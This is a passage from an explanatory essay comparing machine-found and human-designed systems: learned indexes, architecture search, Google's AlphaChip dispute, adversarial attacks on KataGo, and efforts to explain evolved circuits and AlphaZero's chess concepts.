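Versions of Fugu up to 11 months old did as well as one that was retrained every day, so Fugu kept its whole gain after most of a year on the same website. Nobody knows whether those versions would have worked for another service in another country. If a new kind of connection made Fugu's predictions worse, the problem would be easy to notice, because its network only predicts arrival times, which the server can check within seconds, and an ordinary planner makes the choice.

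The trial also casts doubt on smaller studies. Even with more than 2.5 years of video for each algorithm, its figures for frozen time were uncertain by 13 to 21 per cent. Earlier papers had reported improvements of 3 to 25 per cent, some from real-world tests lasting hours or days. Yan and colleagues mention that Facebook tested an algorithm like Pensieve on 30 million streams and detected no change in freezing beyond what chance could explain.

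Citing tests on Pantheon, a platform that Yan, Ma and colleagues built for comparing congestion control across the internet, they also note that Remy's rules gave inconsistent results on real networks. However, Yan reports in his thesis that Indigo, a controller that learned in emulation by imitating expert algorithms, performed well over the real internet.

### Database indexes and caches

Databases use indexes to find records quickly. The usual kind, a B-tree, narrows down a record's location in a series of steps. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2018), Kraska, Beutel and colleagues trained small models to predict a record's position from its key, much as a person looking up "walrus" opens a dictionary near the end. The program stores the model's largest error and searches that far on either side of the prediction. This learned index was up to 70 per cent faster than well-optimised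 B-trees and used about a tenth of the memory.

*RadixSpline* (Kipf, Marcus and colleagues, 2020) describes a much simpler index that approximates the positions with straight lines and uses a small table to find the right line. It has only two settings, needs one pass through the data and was competitive with the learned models in both speed and size. This design therefore provides most of the learned index's advantage over B-trees, and an engineer can draw it on paper.

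Adding new records is a harder test for both. If a program adds 1,000 records near the start of a sorted list, every later record moves 1,000 places, and an index that searches only 100 places either side of its predicted position will miss them. The engineer has to rebuild the index or leave room for additions, whereas a B-tree handles additions in its normal operation.

Caches keep copies of popular files close to users and have to discard something when they fill up. The ideal choice is the file whose next request is furthest in the future, which nobody can know in advance. In *Learning Relaxed Belady for Content Distribution Network Caching*, Song, Berger and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict when files would next be requested and kept retraining it on recent requests. In simulations with records from six real caches, the model cut the traffic needed to fetch missing files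 by 4 to 25 per cent compared with a typical commercial design.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *SIEVE is Simpler than LRU*. Their rule marks a file when somebody requests it. To make room, the rule moves a pointer along the queue, unmarking each marked file until it reaches an unmarked one, which it discards. On more than 45 per cent of 1,559 records of cache requests, this rule had fewer misses than all nine algorithms they compared it with. The two papers used different records and baselines, so their results don't show how much a learned cache would gain over SIEVE. But they do suggest that the learned cache could have been tested against a stronger baseline than "a typical commercial design".

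### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

A congestion rule can fail because other senders behave in a way its designers didn't expect. Go programs can also fail against unexpected opponents, and some people have deliberately looked for these failures. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself, so it faced only one kind of opponent during training.

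Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first version of this attacker got KataGo to pass early, ending the game when the rules gave the attacker more points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

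The next attacker found a weakness that was much harder to fix. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. That win rate would imply an Elo lead of more than 600 points, yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. Its training used about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

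People could copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He won even when he gave it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One trained KataGo for nine rounds, each against a new attacker, and the other replaced its network with a different type. In the table, the number of positions measures how far KataGo looked ahead.

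| KataGo's defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| None, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice with rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 (new trick without a ring) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, then a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

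A different type of network also lost to attacks with rings, so the fault probably lies in learning through self-play. The defences made attacks harder, particularly when KataGo looked far ahead, but each worked mainly against the attacks used in its training. Tseng and colleagues found that the variations of the attack looked much alike to people, who easily defended against all of them. An experienced player can quickly explain the danger to a novice.

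KataGo keeps its whole advantage against ordinary opponents, and no understandable Go program comes close to it. An undefended KataGo loses almost all of that advantage against an opponent who knows the trick. Someone who uses it to review their own games risks very little. A bank that used a similarly trained program to trade against strangers would risk much more, because the strangers could make money by finding the program's weak spot.

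## Neural architecture search and chip layout: whether the human design had a fair chance

Someone has to decide how to arrange the layers of a neural network like KataGo's before it can be trained. Around 2016, some researchers began leaving that decision to programs, and their early results suggested that programs did it better than people. Much of the advantage disappeared when other researchers gave simpler methods the same computers and training tricks. A long dispute over a Google program that lays out computer chips is also about how much effort went into the rival designs.

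### What an architecture search chooses

A neural network's architecture specifies which operations its layers perform, how wide they are and how they connect. Training then sets the weights, which are opaque whether a person or a search designed the architecture, so only the architecture can be understandable. ResNet-50, which Microsoft researchers designed in 2015, is easy to understand in this sense. It repeats one kind of block, and each block adds its input to its output so that information can pass through dozens of layers without fading. Searches often produce irregular architectures, with no stated reason for any particular connection.

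The search space is the set of plans the program may choose from. In one widely used space, named after the DARTS search method, people fix the network as a stack of small units called cells, and the program designs the cells. Each cell has four nodes. Each node takes input from two earlier points and applies an operation, such as a 3-by-3 convolution, to each input. This allows about a billion cells. A network uses two kinds of cell, so there are about 10¹⁸ possible plans.

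The search method uses reinforcement learning, evolution or gradients to choose which plans to try. Scoring the plans takes the most computation, because each one is a network that needs training. Early searches trained every candidate separately. Many later ones train a single large network that contains all the candidates, and each candidate uses that network's weights. This method, called weight sharing, cut the computation for a search from thousands of days on a graphics processor (GPU) to a few.

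The early results looked impressive. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists published error rates on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. An evolutionary search found AmoebaNet-B, which mislabelled 2.55 per cent of the test photographs. Shake-Shake, a human-designed network, mislabelled 2.56 per cent but had 26.2 million weights, compared with AmoebaNet-B's 2.8 million. The search took 3,150 GPU-days, or more than eight years on a single GPU.

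### Random choice as a rival

Li and Talwalkar suspected that researchers had compared their searches with weak versions of random search. The DARTS paper, for instance, had tried only 24 random plans on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar trained hundreds of random plans briefly, kept the best quarter, gave those four times as much training, and repeated the process. This let them try more than 700 plans in nine GPU-days. They also combined random search with weight sharing.

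| Method | Average error on CIFAR-10 | Search cost, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 5 |
| Random search, as published with DARTS | 3.29% | 4 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 9.7 |

DARTS's advantage over random search fell from 0.53 percentage points to 0.25 when random search used early stopping, and to 0.07 when it used weight sharing. The last figure makes random search look slightly better than it was, because its average error with weight sharing was 2.92 per cent over six complete runs. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

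*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random search, which tries many plans and keeps the best, from random sampling, which takes one plan at random and uses it. Random sampling should be very easy to beat. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues ran three search methods, DARTS, ENAS and NAO, ten times each and compared the results with ten randomly sampled plans. On CIFAR-10, the randomly sampled networks averaged 96.44 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.62 for DARTS, 96.79 for ENAS and 96.86 for NAO. On a language task, DARTS and ENAS did about as well as random sampling, and NAO did worse.

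Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly outperformed random sampling. That is a little too strong for the photographs. ENAS and NAO beat random sampling there by less than half a percentage point, but by the paper's own statistical tests, chance would produce advantages that large about 1 per cent of the time or less.

Weight sharing was partly to blame. Yu and colleagues took a space of only 32 plans for the language task, trained each plan separately ten times and ranked them. They then compared this ranking with the one from weight sharing, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of plans and 0 if they agree on only half. The correlation was −0.004, about what random scores would give. On a space of image networks it was 0.195, which means the rankings agreed on about 60 per cent of pairs. The search methods clearly beat random sampling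 on that space when Yu and colleagues trained them without weight sharing.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight methods on five collections of images. They measured each method's improvement over random plans from its own search space, trained in the same way:

relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy after search − accuracy of random plans) ÷ accuracy of random plans

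In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search method did worse than random sampling. Across all 40, the difference from random sampling ranged from −3.44 to +2.87 per cent. The methods were more consistent on CIFAR-10, where their developers had tuned them, than on the other datasets.

### Where an accuracy gain comes from

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random plans from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The worst reached 96.18 per cent accuracy and the best 97.56. When people have already chosen a space in which nearly every plan works well, searching it can improve accuracy only a little. Retraining the same plan from different random starting weights changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39.

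Their measurements make it possible to divide up a typical reported gain:

reported gain = gain from training recipe + gain from search space + gain from search

A paper might compare a network found by search and trained with every available trick to a plainly trained random network from a cruder search space.

| Source of the gain | What Yang and colleagues compared | Difference in accuracy, percentage points |
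|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Random plans with plain training and with many tricks, such as altering the training images and training for longer | just over 3 |
| Search space | Random plans using the usual operations and using a deliberately poor set | 0.18 |
| Search | The best search result and random plans from the same space | 0.69 |

The three figures total about 3.9 points. The training recipe accounts for more than three-quarters of that and the search for less than a fifth. The sum is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. The figure for the search space is also too low, because both sets of operations went into the same human-designed stack of cells, and Yang and colleagues found that the stack mattered more than the operations.

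Most of the apparent gain from these searches therefore came from work that people had done. But a randomly chosen architecture is no easier to explain than one found by search, so the results don't show how much accuracy people give up by using an architecture they understand. Measuring that requires a comparison with simple human-designed networks.

### Simple networks with the same training

Li and Talwalkar's language results include such a comparison. The human design was the LSTM, a network from the 1990s with gates that control what it keeps and discards. Designs were scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. An LSTM scored 57.3, and the published DARTS result was 55.7. Automatically tuning the LSTM's settings, without changing its architecture, improved its score to 56.3.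 That removed one point of the 1.6-point gap and left a difference of about 1 per cent. The tuning took 13 GPU-days and the DARTS search took two, so this comparison somewhat favours the LSTM.

Another LSTM, with a more flexible output layer, scored 54.4 and beat all the searched designs. Li and Talwalkar think the same output layer would have improved their searched design too.

Something similar happened with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019 Google researchers reported that EfficientNet, a family of networks built on a searched design, raised accuracy from ResNet-50's 76.3 per cent to about 83 per cent with a similar amount of computation. In 2021 Ross Wightman and two colleagues trained the original ResNet-50 architecture with newer methods and reached 80.4 per cent. About 60 per cent of the reported gain was therefore available without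 changing the human design. The newer methods might also have improved EfficientNet, so the remaining gap of less than three points may understate the searched design's advantage.

Two other projects improved the architecture without making it harder to understand. Facebook researchers trained hundreds of random networks at a time and looked for what the good ones had in common. In 2020 they reduced what they had learned to a short rule for the width of each block:

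width of block = starting width + slope × position of block

The program rounds these widths so that neighbouring blocks have the same width. The Facebook team used random search to find this rule, which people can understand. Networks that follow it, called RegNets, beat EfficientNets of similar size under the same training, except at the smallest sizes, and ran up to five times as fast on GPUs.

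ConvNeXt, from 2022, started with ResNet-50. Better training raised its accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent. The designers then changed one feature at a time, such as the size of the convolutions, and measured the effect until the network reached 82 per cent. This was slightly better than a comparable transformer, the kind of network that had been overtaking convolutional ones. People had designed the transformer too, so the comparison is not direct evidence about search. It does show that designers can give a reason and a measurement for every step and still reach the best accuracy of the day.

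### What the defenders of search say

The search space is good partly because people used the results of earlier searches to decide what to put in it. When Google researchers reduced the list of permitted operations from 13 to eight in 2018, they dropped the ones that an earlier search had never used. A random plan from a later space therefore benefits from that search, so subtracting the random plan's accuracy understates what search achieved. This is a good objection to the claim that search is useless. It is weaker evidence that the best designs are hard to explain, because people can learn a shorter list of useful operations and apply it themselves.

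Small differences in accuracy can also matter. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) used a space of about 423,000 image networks for which other researchers had already recorded every result. Random search averaged 93.66 per cent accuracy even after training 2,000 networks, while the best network in the space reached 94.18 per cent. The gap is only half a percentage point, but it means the best network made about 8 per cent fewer mistakes than those random search found.

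Random search also gets worse as the space gets larger and more varied. The best of 100 random tries will typically be in about the top 1 per cent of plans, as *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) explains. That is enough if half the plans are good, but if only one in a million is good, 100 tries will almost certainly miss it. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested progressively larger spaces on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection for detecting objects in photographs. They found realistic tasks on which efficient search clearly beat random search. However, *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) found that a method that does well on two popular test spaces may do badly on others, and that settings tuned on one space often work poorly elsewhere. A company with a new problem therefore can't assume that a published search method will help.

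The case for search is strongest when hardware is very limited. A phone may run one operation quickly and another slowly for reasons that depend on its processor and memory, and working out every combination by hand is tedious. In 2018 Google's MnasNet search scored candidate networks partly by their measured running time on a Pixel phone. The resulting network ran 1.8 times as fast as the human-designed MobileNetV2 and was half a percentage point more accurate, a large gain for anyone running a network on that phone. The comparison would better show how much performance is lost by requiring an understandable design if someone had also tuned MobileNetV2's widths and depths using running times measured on the same phone.

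### AI agents that design networks

Since 2025, language models have taken over more of the work. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes AgentNAS, in which a language model writes the search space and an evolutionary method explores it. Evolutionary search and random search of the same space each won on three of six tasks, so the gains came mainly from the space. Brooks had argued, in his reply to Sutton's bitter lesson, that human ingenuity moves to another part of the job, but in AgentNAS a language model does that part by writing the search space.

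Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe a more independent system, ASI-Arch. It ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, which lets a language model relate each word to earlier ones with less computation than standard attention, and found 105 architectures that Xu and colleagues call state of the art. The best improved on the human-designed DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, also a human design, did.

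That ratio doesn't give the size of the improvement. If Mamba2 was half a point better than DeltaNet, the new design was less than a point and a half better. Picking the best of so many results also exaggerates its quality. If all 1,773 designs were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest score would still be about 0.34 points above the average. Retraining the winner several times would remove that exaggeration. To learn how much performance would be lost by keeping DeltaNet, somebody would also have to tune DeltaNet with a comparable number of experiments.

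*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, in which a language-model agent edits the code that trains a small network, runs the code for five minutes and keeps the change if the network predicts unseen text better. The agent can change the architecture and the training recipe together, so its gain doesn't show which one helped. Running a second agent that may change only the recipe would separate their effects. The five-minute limit also favours changes that help early in training, even if they make no difference later.

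Agents may prove better than evolution at producing designs that people can understand, since they work from stated ideas. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) reports a small image network whose main novelty can be described in a phrase, "a small bank of learned global vectors". It matches or beats several hand-engineered networks with fewer weights. But an agent's stated reason for a change could be wrong even if the change works. To test the reason, engineers would have to remove or alter the vectors and see whether the network's behaviour changes as it should if the reason is right.

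### Google's chip-layout program

A modern chip contains large ready-made blocks, called macros, many of which are memory. Somebody has to decide where the macros go before software places millions of smaller components and wires everything together. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could do this in under six hours, with layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named the program AlphaChip. The six hours did not include pre-training on 20 other sections of chips.

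AlphaChip puts the macros on a grid one at a time. Wiring the whole chip to test each layout would take too long, so the program tries to lower an estimate called the proxy cost:

proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Each term is on its own scale, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space.

*Stronger Baselines*, a manuscript from another group at Google, soon argued that simulated annealing did better. This older method makes random changes, such as swapping two macros, much as STOKE does in its search for faster code, but it accepts fewer changes for the worse as it runs. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, similarly concluded that both annealing and human experts did better, as Communications of the ACM reported. Goldie and Mirhoseini replied that the San Diego group hadn't pre-trained the program, according to The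 Register (2023). In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), they and Google's Jeff Dean added that the group had used too little computation and outdated chip technology. They also said that their own scripts, run on the *Stronger Baselines* data, had beaten its annealing results, which would mean that AlphaChip was the method given too little effort in that comparison.

### The repeat with pre-training

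The San Diego group answered most of these objections in a much larger study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised in late 2025). They started from Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, increased the number of programs collecting experience from 26 to 256, and trained for twice as long as Google suggests. On the one test chip Google has made public, they got a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787, which suggests they were running the program properly.

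They also improved the annealing by running eighty copies at once and, after each tenth of the run, replacing the worse layouts with copies of the best eight. The comparison also included a commercial tool from the chip-software company Cadence and layouts by human experts, who took less than 12 hours for each design. The table shows the wire length of the finished layouts for one commercial manufacturing process, with pre-trained AlphaChip's layout counted as 1.

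| Test design | Simulated annealing | Commercial tool | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| BlackParrot | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| MemPool Group | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Across three designs and three manufacturing processes, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases and a version of AlphaChip in the other three. AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing, the total amount by which signals arrive too late, beating annealing in six of the nine cases. It was also far better than the commercial tool on BlackParrot in the process shown in the table. But it needed much more computation. For BlackParrot in another process, Cheng and colleagues estimate 21,507 processor-hours for AlphaChip, 896 for annealing and fewer than three for the commercial tool.

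A layout found by simulated annealing is no easier to understand than one from AlphaChip, so that part of the dispute is about which kind of search works better. The human layouts are more relevant to what is lost by requiring understanding, because an expert can at least give reasons for putting a memory near the circuits that use it. In the table's process, a company that insisted on the human layouts over the commercial tool's would have used between 7 and 23 per cent more wire, but its signals would have been late by a smaller total on all three designs.

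Cheng and colleagues also found that the proxy cost is a poor guide to the finished chip. They ranked 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts by proxy cost and by their final measurements. The rankings had a correlation of 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for how late the latest signal arrived. On that second measure, the layout with the lower proxy cost was the better of a pair only about 53 per cent of the time. Lowering the proxy cost further may therefore not improve the chip.

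### Where the dispute stands

Google has used AlphaChip to help design several generations of its TPU chips for AI and its Axion processors, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. The layouts are therefore good enough to manufacture, but Google hasn't published a comparison with annealing or a commercial tool for those chips, so we can't tell whether either would have produced worse layouts. Commercial interest continues, with Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reporting that Ricursive, a start-up founded by AlphaChip's creators, reached a valuation of $4 billion.

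*Nature* investigated the original paper and did not retract it, but published an addendum on its methods. Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* argues that the paper withheld important steps and most of the data needed to check it. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and the journal that published his article has attached a notice saying it is investigating his disclosures. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues, whose data and scripts are public, knew of no successful outside reproduction of Google's claims.

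On the public evidence, the critics are right that AlphaChip hasn't been shown to beat good existing methods. Their tests didn't cover an option in newer versions to pass part of the job to a conventional placement program. Cheng and colleagues left it off because they wanted to test the original claim. Google's engineers may get better results with that option, and with pre-training on chips that nobody else can see.

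### A fair trial

Google could settle much of this dispute by running AlphaChip on public test designs. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip works, "we would all be astonished at how good it is". In a talk, Madden (2026) described the field's long-running contests, in which independent experts run every group's program and check the results.

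A recent contest organised by the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the start-up Partcl gave every entry the same limit on running time, but still scored entries on proxy cost. naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First* reports a winning average proxy cost of 0.9507, with no overlapping macros. In a better contest, the organisers would complete the wiring and then measure timing, power and wire length. They would use designs that no entrant had seen, count pre-training towards the time limit, and give human experts a fixed number of hours and the same software for checking their work.

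In a fair comparison of network architectures, one team could run a search while another adjusted the few numbers that define a RegNet. Both teams would get the same total computation for design and training, including failed attempts. The organisers would also train architectures picked at random from the first team's search space, to see how much of the result came from the search and how much from the space. They would then test the final designs on images collected after the design work ended, and on the phones or GPUs the networks were meant to run on.

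Each finished network would need several training runs. In Li and Talwalkar's tests, the error rate of a single plan typically varied by about 0.1 percentage points from one run to the next. With one run of each design, a gap of 0.1 points could easily be luck. With ten runs each, the uncertainty in the difference would be:

0.1 × √(2 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.045 points

A gap of 0.1 would then be a little over twice the uncertainty, about the smallest difference the organisers could reasonably take seriously.

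## Explaining a machine-found design after it works

A fair contest can show how much better an opaque design is than the best understandable one, but the gap may close later if people work out how the opaque design works. They can find out what its parts do, or they can distil it into rules by producing a readable program that imitates it and measuring how much worse the program performs.

Thompson's evolved tone circuit shows the difference between knowing what a design does and knowing how it works. Anyone who tests the circuit can see that it outputs 5 volts for the high tone and 0 volts for the low one. An engineer could build a conventional circuit that follows the same rule without learning anything about how Thompson's 32 cells told the tones apart.

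### Taking the tone circuit apart

In 1999, three years after the paper on that circuit, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained nearly everything about the circuit except how it measured time. People who retell the story often say, mostly wrongly, that nobody ever worked out how the circuit functioned.

Thompson and Layzell started from the version in which Thompson had already fixed, or "clamped", every cell that made no difference. As they slowly raised the input from 1 to 10 kilohertz, the output began flickering between 0 and 5 volts and spent more and more time at 5. Since it was always at one level or the other, some of the cells were probably acting as ordinary logic gates. They therefore drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contained loops that fed signals back to where they had started. Digital designers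 allow such loops to act only at controlled moments, such as the ticks of a clock, but this circuit had no clock.

The loops were more orderly than they looked. Some gates ignore their other inputs when one input has a certain value. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 0 whenever any input is 0. Whenever the tone was high, a series of such gates broke every loop in parts A and B, so those parts settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds and stayed there until the tone went low. Part C was a loop that held a 0 or 1 and supplied the output.

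A square-wave tone is high for half of each cycle, which is 500 microseconds at 1 kilohertz and 50 microseconds at 10 kilohertz. Thompson and Layzell gave the circuit single pulses of these lengths, and it responded correctly, although the genetic algorithm had never tested it on single pulses. The output changed only after a pulse had ended, and it reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds.

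The circuit was therefore measuring the length of each pulse, yet it seemed inactive while the pulse lasted. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity in any of the loops. They also built a detector from two cells to catch signals too brief to see from outside, and it caught none.

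They then tried to reproduce the circuit. A simulation never distinguished the tones, even when they varied its time delays and its stray capacitance, the unintended storage of charge in wires and transistors. A copy made from separate chips didn't work either. The timing apparently depended on some physical property of the original chip that the logic diagram left out.

Thompson and Layzell found a better clue in the circuit's ancestors. They went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the length of the pulse. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. In the final circuit, part A oscillated in much the same way after each pulse, and parts B and C turned the first 100 nanoseconds of that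 oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this conversion in simulation.

This also explained the cells that had no wired path to the output but still mattered. They all lay on or beside the paths that carried signals from part A to the other two parts. Fixing one of these cells probably changed the delay along such a path, since changing the delays in the simulation had a similar effect.

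Thompson and Layzell never found out how the length of a pulse affected the way part A started to oscillate. They ruled out signals circulating in the loops, the chip's own heat, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

Even so, they could judge whether the circuit was likely to keep working. Some circuits work for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour without any outside disturbance. The genetic algorithm tested each candidate for only five seconds, so it couldn't have detected such a fault. But every time the tone went high, the whole circuit returned to the same fixed logic state. With a 1-kilohertz tone this happened 1,000 times a second, so a small error had almost no chance to build up. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely.

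That argument works without an explanation of the timing, but it doesn't extend to new hardware or temperatures. Warming or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies that the circuit distinguished, and nobody could calculate in advance how well the circuit would work on another chip. An engineer who read the analysis could predict how the circuit would respond to an unfamiliar series of pulses, but would still have to test it on every chip.

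### Explaining the strange detectors

Krenn and colleagues, who used Urania to design gravitational-wave detectors, began in a similar way. A program made each mirror in turn as transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if the detector's sensitivity hardly fell. This usually removed most of the lasers. They then simplified three of the best designs further by hand and optimised them again.

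In most of the designs Krenn and colleagues studied, two weaker lasers feed the arms separately, instead of the single laser in LIGO. The general-purpose detector needs two 36-watt lasers, compared with a single 152-watt laser in Voyager. The arrangement responds to a gravitational wave just as LIGO's does, and engineers have one less thing to keep aligned. Two lasers may be hard to keep exactly synchronized, but the researchers think engineers could split the light from a single laser instead.

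The detector designed for supernovae has a more surprising feature, a pair of mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each. Light pushes these mirrors slightly, and their movement changes the light. To find out how much this mattered, Krenn and colleagues simulated the detector again with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move. They found that the moving mirrors amplified the signal about a thousandfold while adding only a little noise. This was a new generalisation of the optical spring, an effect physicists had already used in LIGO's layout.

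They checked the general-purpose design in a similar way. Its three-kilometre ring sends a little light back into the main instrument. They blocked that path in the simulation and found that the returning light improves sensitivity at one low frequency by a factor of 1.4. Tests like these make an explanation much more convincing than a plausible story about what each mirror is for, because they show what happens when someone removes a part.

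These explanations still cover only three of more than 50 designs. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the techniques are "still completely alien" to the researchers. The three explanations also apply to simplified versions of the designs. The simplified neutron-star detector is only half as sensitive as the original, and Krenn and colleagues have not explained the difference. Jonathan Klimesch, who works with Krenn, has argued that physicists will need new tools to understand such designs (Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*).

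Some machine-found designs are puzzling only because they are unfamiliar. Another of Krenn's programs looked for ways to do entanglement swapping, which creates a quantum link between two particles that have never met. The result looked nothing like the standard experiment, which Anton Zeilinger had designed in 1993. Krenn told Quanta Magazine, "I was convinced that it must be wrong." But the new design was simpler than Zeilinger's and relied on a known effect from another area of optics. A mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work, and a team in China built it in 2024. In this case, physicists lost only time by insisting on an explanation.

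### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A chess network has too many weights to study one at a time, so researchers look for ideas that it seems to use. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many familiar human concepts inside AlphaZero, even though it learned chess by playing against itself.

Familiar concepts may account for only part of such a network's strength. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined another network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. If guessing would have been right about half the time, the deeper layers contained little that people would recognise.

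Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the unfamiliar ideas. The researchers recorded the network's internal values, called activations, at each step of the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position, and of several worse lines. They then looked for a list of numbers, v, that separated the two:

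v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in a worse line)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The condition had to hold at every step. Many lists could satisfy it, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero. For example, if AlphaZero prefers lines in which White's pieces become more active, the resulting list might track that activity.

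Most of the lists were useless, and Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the lists. The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining list from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining lists, so fewer than two in every 100 passed both filters.

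Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
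| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the study was very small, and its result is less certain than Schut and colleagues suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. With results that uneven, the standard error would be at least 0.3. Chance alone would still be unlikely to explain the whole gain.

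A bigger problem is that the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players this experienced look for surprising ideas anyway. A control group could have tested this by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. If that group had improved just as much, the particular concepts wouldn't have mattered.

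One puzzle shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move slightly weakened Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

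Schut and colleagues could explain that position well, but they admit it isn't obvious exactly what the concept's different positions have in common. A grandmaster may therefore learn to use an idea that nobody can put into words. That is valuable to a chess player, but it wouldn't help an engineer who had to predict what AlphaZero would do in a new position. The study explained a few of AlphaZero's ideas, but the rest of the system remained opaque.

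### What Go players learned

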